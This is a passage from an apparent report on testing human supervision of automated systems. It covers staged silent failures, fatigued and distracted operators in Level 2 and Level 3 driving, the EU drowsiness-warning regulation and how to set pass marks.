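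Morey and colleagues call their method Joint Activity Testing. The tester assembles cases of increasing difficulty, including some where the AI does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it is badly wrong. People work through the cases with and without the AI, and the tester reports the results separately for each level of AI performance. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) reduces this to two minimum requirements, which are to test people and AI together and to cover the full range of AI performance. Morey and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slower and costs more than running an algorithm on a benchmark. However, it is hard to see what other method would work for confident errors.

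### From hazards to a list of tests

A developer of a safety-critical product should already have a hazard analysis, a systematic list of the ways the product could cause harm. A tester can turn this list into a set of staged failures.

1. Take each job the AI does and ask what would happen if it did the job wrongly, did it too late, stopped doing it, or did it when it shouldn't. For each answer, write down the first sign an operator could notice and the time budget.
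2. Add failures from incident records: crash investigations, logs of past takeovers, complaints and interviews with users. These often contain things that a hazard analysis misses. Several users in the study of automation disengagements had switched off their car's automation by accident while nudging the wheel to show that they were holding it.
3. Remove any failure for which the time budget is too short for anyone to respond, since the developer can fix these only by redesigning the system.
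4. Group the remaining failures by what the operator would notice and have to do. A dirty sensor, a software bug and a misclassified object can all leave a car heading for a stationary vehicle without braking. The driver faces the same problem each time, so one staged failure can stand for all three.
5. From each group, stage the version with the faintest sign and the least time, at a point where the system has always coped before. Choose groups by how much harm they could do as well as by how often they occur, since rare failures are the ones operators are least prepared for.
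6. Have someone other than the developer make the final selection, and don't reveal it to the people who design the alarms and the training. Otherwise the developer can coach participants for the test.

Applied to the Tempe crash, this procedure would produce a test quite unlike Uber's closed-course exercises. After the operator had supervised an uneventful drive for at least half an hour, a dummy pedestrian would cross the car's path away from a crosswalk, and the car would neither slow down nor sound an alert.

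### Failures that nobody foresaw

Tests can't stage failures that nobody has thought of, and those may be the most dangerous ones. Morey and colleagues concede that no testing before release can cover every situation, and they warn that patching each problem a test reveals won't make a system safe, partly because patches can introduce new problems. They would rather use tests to help people recognise and recover from failures they haven't seen before.

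Grouping failures by what the operator notices partly answers the objection. Engineers can foresee that a car might fail to brake, even though they may not foresee that a certain pattern of shadows will confuse its camera. The driver needs to catch the braking failure whatever its cause. The tester can also leave one group of failures out of the manual and training to see how participants cope with failures they haven't been prepared for.

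Some failures will still produce signs that no one imagined, and a pass is little evidence that operators can handle those. The Volvo experiments give no reason to assume that competence carries over from one failure to another, so a developer should claim only that operators can handle the groups of failures it tested. A poor result, however, also casts doubt on how operators would handle untested failures. If more than a quarter of drivers hit an obstacle of a kind that their training had covered, it would be rash to rely on them for failures that no training covers.

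## Testing operators who are tired or under-stimulated

An operator who has just sat down can easily handle a failure that someone who has been watching a quiet road for an hour might not. HFES wants demonstrations to allow for low vigilance, but doesn't say how tired participants should be or how to tire them. "Tired" covers at least four states, and a tester has to produce each of them differently.

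| State | How to induce it | Time needed | Operators it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement: detection gets worse or slower as a spell of watching goes on | Have participants watch for rare events without a break or a clock | 10 to 40 minutes | A driver supervising a Level 2 car; a controller watching for alarms |
| Passive fatigue: tiredness from having too little to do | Give participants a monotonous drive or shift and nothing else to do | 15 to 50 minutes | A Level 3 driver on an empty motorway; plant staff on a quiet shift |
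| Sleepiness from lost sleep or time of day | Restrict sleep the night before, or test at night or in mid-afternoon | One short night, or a well-chosen hour | A nurse on nights; a driver who sets off before dawn |
| Grogginess after waking (sleep inertia) | Let participants fall asleep, then wake them with the takeover request | A nap of 20 to 60 minutes | A doctor on call; a driver who dozes off while the car drives |

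Operators can also be tired and under-stimulated at the same time. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested 59 people who had kept to their usual sleep, which averaged about six hours a night. Each spent about 48 minutes driving a simulator by hand and another 48 supervising a simulated self-driving car. The researchers counted slow rolling eye movements, which occur as people drift towards sleep. In the first of three groups, participants averaged 14.5 of these movements while supervising and 5.0 while driving. They were equally short of sleep both times, so driving by hand had apparently reduced their sleepiness.

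A tester who wants to study passive fatigue alone therefore has to know how participants have slept. Flynn-Evans and colleagues had their participants wear wrist monitors for two weeks beforehand. The experiment in *Asleep at the automated wheel* separated the causes by inducing mainly sleep-related fatigue in some of its 60 drivers and mainly task-related fatigue in the others. It then followed both groups through twelve five-minute blocks of driving.

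### How quickly watching deteriorates

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people supervise a simulated partly automated car for 40 minutes. Participants watched for cars that had stopped at junctions partly in their lane, a hazard the automation couldn't detect. As the drive went on, participants missed many more of these cars and reacted more slowly to the ones they noticed. Their false alarm rate stayed about the same. If they had merely become more reluctant to respond, false alarms should have fallen too, so they had probably become worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones.

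When the team repeated the task with 60 drivers, detection fell between the first ten minutes and the second, so a test may not need to be very long to produce a vigilance decrement. But the task was unusually busy. A stopped car appeared every two or four seconds and stayed in view for about a third of a second. Participants did worse at the faster rate, and they found the work demanding and stressful. These results suggest their attention was overloaded, which is almost the opposite of what happens to someone on an empty motorway.

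Researchers disagree about which of the two usually causes the decrement. *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* argues that passive monitoring and monotony can also cause it. A tester doesn't have to settle the dispute but must copy the pace of the real job. If a plant controller sees one ambiguous reading an hour, a test that shows one every four seconds will tire the controller in a different way than the job does.

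The decrement also appears outside the laboratory. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive four Level 2 cars on real roads while doing a detection task, and recorded their response times over eight consecutive periods. Performance declined more with the automation on than off. Performance also differed between cars, with the slowest responses in the Volvo. The researchers attributed these differences to the design of the cars' interfaces. If they are right, a developer can't rely on a competitor's test results. In *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2024) also found that automation made the decrement worse.

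### Takeover after fifty dull minutes

Passive fatigue builds reliably when people have nothing to do. In *The effect of prolonged conditionally automated driving on fatigue, physiological activity, and takeover performance*, Coyne, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave drivers in a simulator 50 minutes of automated driving with no other task. By the end, 80% showed signs of sleepiness, and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake.

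It is less clear whether this makes people worse at taking over. *Effects of Task-Induced Fatigue in Prolonged Conditional Automated Driving* (Jarosch, Bellem and Bengler, 2019) describes a Munich experiment in which 73 people did either a lively quiz or a monotonous monitoring task during 50 minutes of Level 3 driving, then had to take over. Those given the monotonous task took over less well. Both groups had spent the same time in an automated car, so a long session won't necessarily tire participants who have something interesting to do.

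However, *How to Counteract Driver Fatigue during Conditional Automated Driving* (Loew, Kurpiers and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Jarosch and colleagues that also compared a quiz with a monotonous monitoring task but had a different result. The monitoring task made drivers sleepier, but they took over just as quickly and controlled the car just as well. This may be a separate experiment. If it is the same one, the review contradicts the original paper on the main result.

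Other results in the review are just as mixed. In one experiment, playing Tetris kept drivers more alert than doing nothing but made no significant difference to how they took over. In another, people who watched a film were sleepier than people who monitored the road, but they took over better. However, drivers who had spent 30 minutes in a fully automated car braked later in an emergency than those who had been driving by hand.

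The takeover request probably explains some of the null results, because most of these experiments used a loud alarm, which rouses a drowsy person. Fatigue should do more harm when a failure is silent, although few experiments have compared silent and announced failures directly. A developer who tests tired drivers only with takeover requests may be measuring how well the alarm wakes them.

Takeover time can also understate how long tired drivers need to check their surroundings and speed. UDV, which researches accidents for Germany's insurers, sponsored a simulator study with 60 drivers, apparently the one reported in *Asleep at the automated wheel*. According to UDV's *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, 90% of moderately tired drivers had switched off the automation within 6 to 7 seconds of a takeover request. But they needed 12 to 15 seconds to make their first checks of the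 mirror and speedometer, up to 6 seconds longer than people who had been driving manually. A test that timed only the switch-off would have missed most of that delay.

UDV concludes that 12 to 15 seconds is enough warning for most tired drivers, which is more than the 10 seconds in UN Regulation 157. It also recommends limiting Level 3 drives to 15 minutes when the driver has no other activity. These are cautious readings of one experiment, and a glance at a mirror is only a rough sign that a driver understands the traffic.

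### Short nights and sudden waking

Sleep loss is hard to enforce in a test. Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, told 24 people to sleep for no more than four hours the night before each of three evening sessions. Participants averaged about four hours, but individual nights ranged from 40 minutes to six and a half hours. If testers assume that participants followed instructions, some could be much more rested than the protocol intends.

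In each session, participants lay back in a reclining simulator seat and had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to sleep. They then received a takeover request, the seat moved upright, and they had 30 seconds to take control. Recordings of brain activity showed that participants were awake just before the request in 20 of the 67 drives in which the researchers could classify the last half-minute. A tester who needs 60 people to wake from sleep should therefore plan for considerably more than 60 naps.

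Participants took 16.4 seconds on average to take over, though they might have been quicker if given less time. They made more errors after waking from any sleep deeper than the lightest stage. The brain-wave differences after deeper sleep were no longer detectable 30 to 60 seconds after takeover. A test of grogginess therefore has to present the hazard immediately after the driver wakes, because the worst of the grogginess may pass if the driver first gets a straight, empty road.

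This state matters even for systems that forbid sleep, since drivers can doze off anyway, as one did in the Volvo experiments.

### Checking that participants are tired enough

A developer can easily claim to have tested tired people even if half of them were wide awake. The most common check of sleepiness is the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 ("extremely alert") to 9 ("very sleepy, great effort to keep awake, fighting sleep"). A rating of 7 means they are sleepy but can stay awake without effort, and 8 means staying awake takes some effort.

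The scale is cheap and needs no equipment, but it relies on people knowing how sleepy they are. Asking them can also make them less sleepy. Loew and colleagues describe an experiment in which a voice assistant spoke to one group of drivers every three minutes. None of them nodded off, while six drivers without the assistant did. Asking for a rating every few minutes could have a similar effect, though giving a single number is less rousing than a conversation.

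Measuring eyelid closure, usually as the percentage of time that the eyes are closed (PERCLOS), avoids the interruption. It works less well when people are busy, and in one experiment in Loew and colleagues' review, the researchers could analyse it only for participants who were doing nothing. It also gives little information about whether someone with open eyes is paying attention, and inattention was the problem with the Volvo drivers who crashed despite watching the road.

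Reaction-time tests measure performance directly. In a common one, the psychomotor vigilance task, people respond as fast as they can each time a signal appears. Flynn-Evans and colleagues ran a five-minute version after each drive. Participants in the second group averaged 273 milliseconds after driving by hand and 294 after supervising, and their average number of lapses (responses slower than half a second) rose from 0.6 to 1.7. But among participants who had listened to music, the results did not differ between driving and supervising, even though eye movements and self-ratings both showed that supervising had made them sleepier. The test also interrupts the job, so a tester can't run it just before a surprise failure.

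Heart rate can mislead testers, because a sleepy operator may have a faster pulse than an alert one. In the experiment by Tomzig and colleagues, people's heart rates were about 9.5 beats per minute higher after they woke from deeper sleep than when they were already awake, even though their brain activity and their own ratings still showed sleepiness. The researchers suspect that the stress of having to act at once raised their heart rates.

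No single measure of drowsiness is good enough, so it makes sense to combine two with different weaknesses, such as participants' own ratings on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale and video scored by people trained to recognise drowsiness. Testers have to measure drowsiness before the failure, because the failure may wake the participant. If they ask for ratings at fixed intervals and stage the failure between two of them, being asked for a rating doesn't warn the participant that a failure is coming. Whoever scores the video should not know how the takeover went.

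### Europe's test with sleepy drivers

Regulators already require one kind of test with drowsy people. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) requires manufacturers to use human participants when they validate systems that warn drivers of drowsiness, because no machine can reproduce how a sleepy person drives.

A manufacturer needs at least 10 participants who resemble the vehicle's intended drivers and did not help develop the system. The manufacturer trains them to rate their sleepiness on the Karolinska scale. Once they first report level 6, they rate themselves about every 5 minutes. The system may warn them at level 7 and must do so by level 8. Manufacturers may replace these ratings with brain recordings, eyelid closure or video scored independently by at least three sleep experts, if they show the method is equivalent.

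The rules deal sensibly with several of the problems above. They recommend muting the warning during the test so that it doesn't wake the participant. A participant counts only after becoming sleepy enough for the system to either warn correctly or miss a warning. If someone's sleepiness ratings go from 7 to 8 and straight back to 6 without a warning, the manufacturer must discard that run as unreliable, but it may not drop participants who produced a valid result.

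The pass mark is much weaker. For each participant, the manufacturer calculates sensitivity:

sensitivity = correct warnings / (correct warnings + missed warnings)

The system passes if average sensitivity is above 40%, or if the lower bound of a 90% confidence interval is above 20%. On an open road, these thresholds fall to 35% and 17.5%. They rise by the same amounts if more than 15 minutes pass between measurements of drowsiness. If a manufacturer tests the minimum of 10 people in a simulator and each becomes sleepy once, a system that warns five of them passes. On an open road, four would be enough. The regulation says in general terms that the design should minimise errors, but the acceptance criteria set no limit on false alarms, so a system that warned everybody all the time would meet them.

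The Commission chose thresholds it considered attainable with immature technology, and a system that detects half of sleepy drivers may still be better than none. But the regulation tests the warning system, not whether the driver can take over. It disregards whatever happens in a test run after a correct warning, and a takeover demonstration would begin at roughly that point.

A developer also can't use approval under this regulation to argue that sleepy people won't be supervising its automation. If one drive in ten involves a driver at level 8 and the system detects 40% of them, six drives in a hundred still have a sleepy driver whom the system hasn't warned. The real figure could be higher, because the regulation recommends detecting drowsiness from steering and lane position, which reveal little about the driver while the automation is steering.

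### How tired is tired enough

A tester can examine operators in three states of increasing severity. The typical state is how users normally are, as in the Flynn-Evans experiment, where participants had slept their usual six hours. The worst permitted state is the most tired an operator can be without breaking a rule, such as in the last hour of the longest allowed night shift or at the end of the longest drive the system allows without a break. The worst foreseeable state includes misuse that the developer has good reason to expect, such as a driver falling asleep.

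Operators should have to meet the pass mark in the worst state the developer permits, because a developer ought to be able to show that people can do their part in any condition in which it allows them to use the system. If operators fail after two hours but pass after 45 minutes, the developer can make the system require a break at 45 minutes, then retest. Printing that limit in a manual wouldn't be enough, since many people won't read it. Rest rules already set a limit for pilots and other professionals, but private drivers mostly have none, so the car's own controls have to impose one.

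Testing operators in the worst foreseeable state will often show that they can't cope. No test is needed to prove that a sleeping driver can't supervise a Level 2 car. For such states, it is more useful to test whether the system detects the operator's condition and brings itself to a safe stop.

Testers also have to decide whether to define the condition by what participants do beforehand or by how tired they become. Suppose that after 50 minutes of automated driving, half the participants are at level 8 or above, and 75% of them take over safely, compared with 95% of the rest. The overall success rate is 85%, which is the right figure for predicting what happens after 50 minutes. A developer who removed the sleepy participants as unsuitable would report 95%. The right figure for judging whether sleepy drivers can cope is 75%. It is safest to report both the 85% and the 75%, and to decide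 in advance which will count as the test result.

In HFES's comparison with manual operation, the group doing the job by hand should have the same sleep beforehand, the same hours and the same route as the group supervising the automation. The tester shouldn't then try to make the manual group as sleepy as the supervising group, because if automation makes people sleepier, that is one of the effects the comparison is supposed to measure.

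### Simulators, roads and the safety of participants

A simulator is usually the only defensible choice for testing severely sleepy operators. Nobody gets hurt when a participant misses the hazard, and the tester can repeat the same failure exactly. But people know they can't be killed in a simulator, so they may let themselves doze when they would fight sleep on a road. Flynn-Evans and colleagues used a 32-inch television and a games steering wheel. This setup is adequate for studying sleepiness but would provide weak evidence about emergency steering. The European Commission requires manufacturers that use a simulator to document its limitations and compare its data with data from a real vehicle, and developers offering a takeover demonstration should do the same.

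Moderate fatigue is practical to study outside a simulator. In *Effects of non-driving related tasks in prolonged conditional automated driving*, Jarosch, Paradies and colleagues studied fatigue in real traffic with a car whose automation was only simulated. Researchers could reasonably use real traffic to find out how tired people become, a closed track with soft obstacles to stage failures for moderately tired people, and a simulator to test anyone short of sleep. If moderately tired participants do about equally well on the track and in the simulator, the simulator's results for sleepier people become more believable.

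For tests on real roads, the Commission requires a safety backup that intervenes when a participant becomes too drowsy to control the vehicle. If the backup is another driver, the vehicle must have a suitable arrangement, such as a second set of pedals. After an intervention, the participant may not continue driving in the test.

In a takeover test, a cautious backup driver may step in before anyone knows whether the participant would have responded. The tester should use the time budget to work out the last moment when the backup driver can safely intervene, and instruct the driver to act then, or earlier if there is unexpected danger. If the participant hasn't responded by that moment, the trial should count as a failure. The tester should report earlier interventions separately, because leaving them out could remove the worst performers from the results.

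Participants also need protection after the test. Tomzig and colleagues paid for taxis to and from the study because their volunteers arrived short of sleep, and told them that they could withdraw at any time. Ethics officers approved the study. A tester should screen out people for whom losing sleep is medically risky, and shouldn't let anyone who is still drowsy drive home. Participants must consent to the fatigue as well as the surprise, knowing that they will lose sleep and may become distressed.

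## Testing operators who are doing something else

A rested, alert operator can still miss a failure because they are reading a message or talking to a colleague. HFES wants developers to account for such competing tasks but doesn't say which ones a test should include. The choice matters because activities that seem equally distracting can delay takeover by very different amounts.

### How a competing task gets in the way

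An operator who is looking elsewhere may miss the failure or the signal that announces it. In *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, Jarosch, Gold and colleagues describe an experiment in which drivers doing a visual task did not reliably notice visual-only takeover requests. Late detection raised the 95th-percentile reaction time from 5.6 to 20.1 seconds. In another experiment in their review, drivers playing Tetris on a mounted tablet first looked at the road about 2 seconds later than drivers listening to an audiobook. Both groups touched the wheel and switched off the automation at about the same time, so the Tetris players had spent less time looking at the road before they took control.

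In a silent failure, no signal draws the operator's eyes back. In the earlier braking example, the driver had 4.0 seconds to start braking for a stationary vehicle. If the vehicle comes into view just as the driver begins a 3-second look at a phone, the driver has 1.0 second left to start braking after looking up.

Occupied hands cause a more consistent delay. On real roads, drivers reading a printed magazine took 5.0 seconds to switch off the automation, compared with 3.5 seconds for drivers playing Tetris on a mounted screen. Drivers who had turned round to search a bag on the back seat took 5.1 seconds. The delay depends partly on what the driver has to do next. In a comparison of reading on handheld and mounted tablets, holding the tablet added about 0.55 seconds when drivers had to steer but only 0.2 when they had to brake, since braking doesn't need hands.

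Tasks that occupy only the operator's thoughts have mixed effects on takeover. Drivers playing a spoken guessing game took over about as well as drivers with nothing to do, and in one experiment drivers on a phone call braked sooner. But a demanding memory task impaired takeover about as much as a visual task did. Jarosch and colleagues suggest that mental work can either absorb the attention a driver needs to understand the traffic or keep the driver alert enough to respond quickly.

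Operators may also be reluctant to stop their other task. Researchers paid drivers for each text they completed and timed the takeover request for when only a few characters remained. The drivers carried on with about 70% of the texts. They had 8 seconds to take over before a sharp bend, and they typically took over with one hand on the wheel.

*Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* (Ch, Fortier and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulator experiments on this reluctance, with 24 drivers each. Drivers received takeover requests while texting and had either 10 or 30 seconds to respond. In the first experiment, a few drivers went back and forth between the phone and the road. They looked up about 1.4 seconds after the request but took 11.9 seconds to take over. The rest didn't look up until 7.3 seconds after the request but took over sooner, after 8.0 seconds on average. In the second experiment,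 drivers were solving puzzles by text, and those who were well into a puzzle were more likely to finish it before taking over.

Ch and colleagues found no difference in how steadily the two groups drove afterwards, but the road was straight and almost empty. Their finding that the timing of the interruption matters is more useful to testers. If a test always introduces the failure between messages, operators will seem more willing to stop the other task than they are.

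### Which features matter most

*Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance* (Shi and Bengler, 2022) pooled experiments on Level 3 driving and expressed each difference in takeover time as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The last column below converts d to seconds using the 1.2-second standard deviation from the earlier lognormal example, so those figures are only illustrative.

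| Comparison | Studies | Cohen's d | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active task instead of monitoring | 12 | 0.66 | 0.8 s |
| Task the driver must put away first, instead of one that leaves the hands free | 11 | 0.63 | 0.75 s |
| Visual task instead of non-visual | 9 | 0.33 | 0.4 s |
| Task whose mental demands are less like those of driving | 22 | 0.10 | 0.1 s |

A delay of 0.75 seconds can be serious. In the lognormal example, it would raise the average takeover time from 2.5 seconds to 3.25. If the spread grew in proportion, the share of drivers taking more than 4 seconds would rise from 10% to about 25%. The delays in different rows can't be added together because the rows overlap. Using a handheld phone, for example, is both an active task and a visual one, and the driver also has to put the phone away.

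The low figure in the last row may understate the effect of some activities. In *Non-driving related tasks' effects on takeover and manual driving behavior*, Shi and Bengler (2022) had members of the public ride in a car on a test track while a hidden driver simulated the automation. Participants played Tetris, watched a documentary, and read and summarised a text, each for about 15 minutes before a takeover request. They took longer to take over after the documentary and the text than after Tetris. The researchers attribute this to Tetris's similarity to driving, since both involve watching objects move and responding to them. A tester who chose Tetris because it seems absorbing could therefore underestimate how long operators take to take over after other activities.

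*Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers in *Transportation Research Part F*, classified tasks by whether they involved sight, hearing, movement and thought. Tasks that combined sight, thought and movement delayed takeover most, and those that combined sight and thought delayed it less. The researchers also tested seven factors that might change the size of a task's effect, and found that most had no significant effect across different scenarios. A developer therefore can't take a result from one setting and apply a standard correction for another. These factors may still matter, because dividing 42 papers into subgroups leaves few in each.

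Like Zhang and colleagues, both meta-analyses link handheld and visual tasks to slower takeovers. But they measure how quickly drivers take over, and a driver can respond promptly and still steer badly. Jarosch and colleagues also point out that all drivers hurry when they have very little time, so differences between tasks may show up in the quality of the takeover instead of its speed.

### Competing tasks and silent failures

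Research on Level 3 driving mostly involves takeover requests. An older laboratory study provides better evidence on failures that the operator must notice unaided. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. Participants did a manual tracking task and managed fuel while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed.

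The researchers varied the percentage of malfunctions that the routine detected. For some participants it stayed low or high throughout, and for others it alternated between the two every 10 minutes. Constant reliability made people worse at noticing failures only when they also had the tracking and fuel tasks to do. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently.

The tracking and fuel tasks were part of the job, so participants weren't neglecting their duties when they missed failures. A developer who tests monitoring on its own could get an excellent result that disappears once operators have the rest of their work to do.

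Those participants met repeated failures, whereas Molloy and Parasuraman's 1996 experiment staged only one per session. In two of its three task conditions, people were less likely to catch the failure when it came late in the session. This suggests that the competing task should run for some time before the tester stages a failure. The third condition showed no such decline, so the tester should measure the effect in the actual job instead of assuming it.

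### Choosing the test task

Testers can sensibly start with the activities the developer permits. If a developer lets the driver of a Level 3 car watch films, the driver must be able to take over while watching one. If many activities are permitted, the tester can pick those likely to occupy the operator's eyes, hands and thoughts most, and those the operator is likely to be least willing to stop. The tester may need more than one, because the same activity may not be the worst in all four respects.

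The tester should then find out what operators do in practice, including things they aren't supposed to do. Useful sources include recordings from earlier versions of the product, incident reports, and trials in which people bring their own belongings and spend the time as they like. Surveys are weaker evidence, because people may not admit to breaking rules.

Finally, the tester has to make sure the task places the same demands on every participant. Researchers often use artificial tasks for this reason, such as finding the odd circle in a crowded display. Real activities are more convincing, but their demands vary a lot from person to person. A good compromise is a real activity with scripted content, such as a fixed set of messages on the same model of phone.

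Telling participants to do another task doesn't guarantee that it will distract them. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), drivers who looked up from a tablet more often drove better after taking over. A tester should therefore record where participants look and how much of the task they complete, and set a minimum level of engagement beforehand. Paying participants for correct answers gives them a reason to keep going, but it may also make the test harsher than ordinary use. In one experiment reviewed by Jarosch and colleagues, drivers took over in 2.4 seconds when they had chosen the task and 3.0 seconds when the same type of task was compulsory.

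### A driver with a phone and an operator on a call

If the product is a Level 3 car whose driver may use a phone, texting is an obvious choice of task for the test, because reading and writing messages are among the activities people most want to do in such cars. Ch and colleagues adapted a scheme for grading phone conversations that a tester could use to script the messages. Some messages give the driver new information to take in, such as a short news story. Others require the driver to recall something, such as the surname of a first boss, or to compose something, such as directions to a restaurant.

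Each participant would hold the phone and answer messages at a fixed rate. The tester would stage the failure halfway through a reply of several sentences, just after the driver's eyes return to the screen. A comparison group would do the same drive with the phone mounted. If that group did much better, the developer could require a mount or move messages to the car's own display. The car could also blank that display when it issues a takeover request, which improved drivers' reaction times in an experiment that Jarosch and colleagues describe. Blanking the display doesn't help when the system fails without issuing a request.

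For a Level 2 car, the same test would involve a forbidden activity, which raises the question of misuse discussed below.

A control-room operator differs because answering calls is part of the job. Suppose call records show that the operator receives an average of six calls an hour but at least 14 in the busiest 5% of hours. The test should use 14 calls an hour, since the developer expects the operator to supervise the plant in those hours too. Actors can play maintenance crews who report a repair, ask for an earlier reading or need instructions for isolating a pump. These three kinds of call correspond to the same three grades of mental demand.

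During a call that requires instructions, an automated valve would stay open and a tank would begin to overfill without an alarm. If the operator has four minutes to close the valve and spends three of them on the call without checking the tank level, one minute remains. The tester should also stage a failure that triggers an alarm, because an operator with a handset to one ear may not hear it.

Driving research can't predict how control-room operators will perform, but it offers an experimental design that testers can use. *When Context Dominates* (2026) tested two hazards (a pedestrian and a crash scene) under three levels of distraction (no task, conversation, and a memory task). A control-room tester could combine two plant failures with no calls, simple calls, and demanding calls. This would show whether calls make it harder to notice failures in general or only certain ones.

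### Whether to test what the rules forbid

Developers can reasonably object to testing operators during activities that the developers prohibit. A driver who texts in a Level 2 car has ignored clear instructions, and makers of ordinary cars don't have to prove that people can text and drive safely. The testing also has no obvious limit, since a developer might ask why a test that includes texting shouldn't include drunkenness. And if a car passed, drivers could assume they were allowed to use their phones.

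HFES asks for realistic conditions, and people's behaviour is part of those conditions. Uber knew before the Tempe crash that some of its operators broke its phone rule, so a test in which everyone obeyed the rule would not have reflected how its operators actually behaved.

The two sides may also mean different things by "misuse". Developers usually mean breaking the rules. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define it as overreliance on automation, which can happen even when a person obeys every rule. They use "automation abuse" to mean automating functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, and argue that such abuse can promote misuse.

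Whether to include an activity in the test should depend mainly on how common it is. Suppose 95% of operators take over safely when they follow the rules and 60% do so when they are using a phone. If people use phones on 10% of drives, takeovers fail 8.5% of the time overall, and phone users account for almost half of the failures. A test that excludes phone users would measure a failure rate of 5%. If people use phones on only 1% of drives, the overall rate is about 5.4%, and excluding phone users changes little. A rare activity may still be worth testing if it makes a catastrophe much more likely.

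When operators commonly do something forbidden, such as texting, the developer should be able to show either that they still take over in time or that the system prevents the activity or stops safely when it detects it. The second option addresses the worry about giving permission, because the developer never has to claim that texting is safe. But the tester must try the safeguard on people who want to use their phones, including people who hold them low or look up briefly to silence a warning.

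For HFES's comparison with manual operation, people doing the job by hand should have their phones within reach too.

### When distraction meets fatigue

Removing every competing task could make some operators worse at taking over. In a 15-minute experiment that Jarosch and colleagues review, drivers doing a quiz stayed alert while those with nothing to do became drowsy, although the quiz didn't improve their takeovers. In the 50-minute Munich experiment, drivers doing a quiz took over better than those doing a monotonous task. An earlier experiment used the same two tasks for 25 minutes and found no difference in takeovers. The difference in duration probably explains the apparently contradictory result in the fatigue review by Loew and colleagues.

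These benefits come from cases where an alarm announced the failure. A quiz may keep a driver awake enough to respond to an alarm but also make a silent failure easier to miss. Developers of Level 2 systems shouldn't assume that a task that helps Level 3 drivers will help Level 2 drivers.

A tester can't work out the effect of fatigue and distraction together by testing each alone. These illustrative success rates show why:

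| | No competing task | Texting |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 minutes | 96% | 88% |
| After 50 minutes | 90% | 66% |

Texting lowers the success rate by 8 percentage points early in the drive, and 50 minutes of monotony alone lowers it by 6. If the effects added up, 82% of tired, texting drivers would succeed. The actual figure of 66% suggests that each problem makes the other worse. A figure of 91% would have suggested that texting offset the monotony.

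Since each participant can be surprised only once, this design needs four separate groups, or 240 people at 60 per group. A developer that can't run all four should test the worst combination it permits. The other groups help explain a failure and show what to change.

Participants who text for the whole 50 minutes may never become tired. It is more realistic to leave them with nothing to do for most of the drive, measure their drowsiness, then send them a message shortly before the failure. This also addresses a criticism by De Winter, Stanton and Eisma, reported by the human factors site Visual Expert, that takeover experiments are usually too short for drivers to become tired, bored or complacent. In the texting experiments by Ch and colleagues, for example, the car drove itself for only 60 seconds before each takeover request.

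## Measuring performance and setting the pass mark

After participants have faced a failure while tired, distracted or both, the tester has to decide which of them succeeded and whether enough did. The rules for both decisions should be written before the first participant arrives, because a developer who writes them after seeing the results can usually find some measure on which the system did well.

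### What to record

| Measure | What the tester records | What a poor result may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | Whether the operator made the situation safe in time | Operators can't act as the safeguard |
| Failures detected | Whether the operator noticed the failure, judging by their actions and an interview straight afterwards | The signs are too faint, or operators have stopped looking for them |
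| Detection time | Time from the first noticeable sign to the first response | Noticing the failure uses up too much of the time budget |
| Control quality | How close the car came to a collision, how hard it braked, how far it strayed from its lane | Operators are rushing, out of practice or unsure what is happening |
| Needless interventions | How often operators intervene when the system is working properly | Normal operation looks like failure, or operators don't trust the system |

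The system should pass or fail on whether the operator avoids harm. The other measures help explain the result, but each can look good even when the operator fails. Nearly all the Volvo drivers who crashed were watching the road, and a driver who swerves into an occupied lane can still have a fast takeover time.

Researchers seldom judge takeovers by their outcome. *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, by Cao, Zhou and colleagues, reviewed 71 papers on Level 3 driving, of which only seven counted collisions. Thirty measured how long drivers took to switch off the automation, and 25 measured the time until their first manoeuvre. The review lists ten definitions of when that manoeuvre begins, with steering thresholds from 0.25 to 10 degrees. If a driver turns the wheel steadily at 10 degrees per second, the lowest and highest thresholds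 give takeover times almost a second apart. A pass mark based on takeover time would therefore be easier to meet if the developer chose a lower threshold.

The outcome also needs a careful definition. In the braking example, success might mean that the participant's own action kept the car from touching the stationary vehicle and from endangering anyone else. This excludes a driver who does nothing and gets lucky, or one who avoids the obstacle by forcing another car off the road. For a plant controller, success could mean closing the valve in time to prevent an overflow. For a clinician, it would mean making the right final decision about the patient.

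Counting only successes and failures discards a lot of information. A driver who stops 30 metres short of the obstacle scores the same as one who stops 10 centimetres short. If most successes are narrow escapes, a developer should worry even if the system passes.

The other measures are most useful after a poor result, when they can help show what to fix. Suppose nine of 60 participants crash. If six of them never responded, the developer should make the failure easier to notice. If all nine saw the obstacle early but waited for the car to deal with it, as many of the Volvo drivers did, making the obstacle more conspicuous wouldn't help much.

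### Telling poor detection from reluctance to act

An operator who intervened constantly would catch every failure, so a detection rate means little without the rate of needless interventions. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements made under uncertainty, combines the two rates. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI systems for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

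The theory separates an operator's sensitivity, written d′, from their criterion, written c. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models act as the overseers, describes sensitivity as how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer, and the criterion as where the overseer draws the line between them. If H is the share of failures in which the operator intervenes and F is the share of normal events in which they intervene needlessly, then:

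d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

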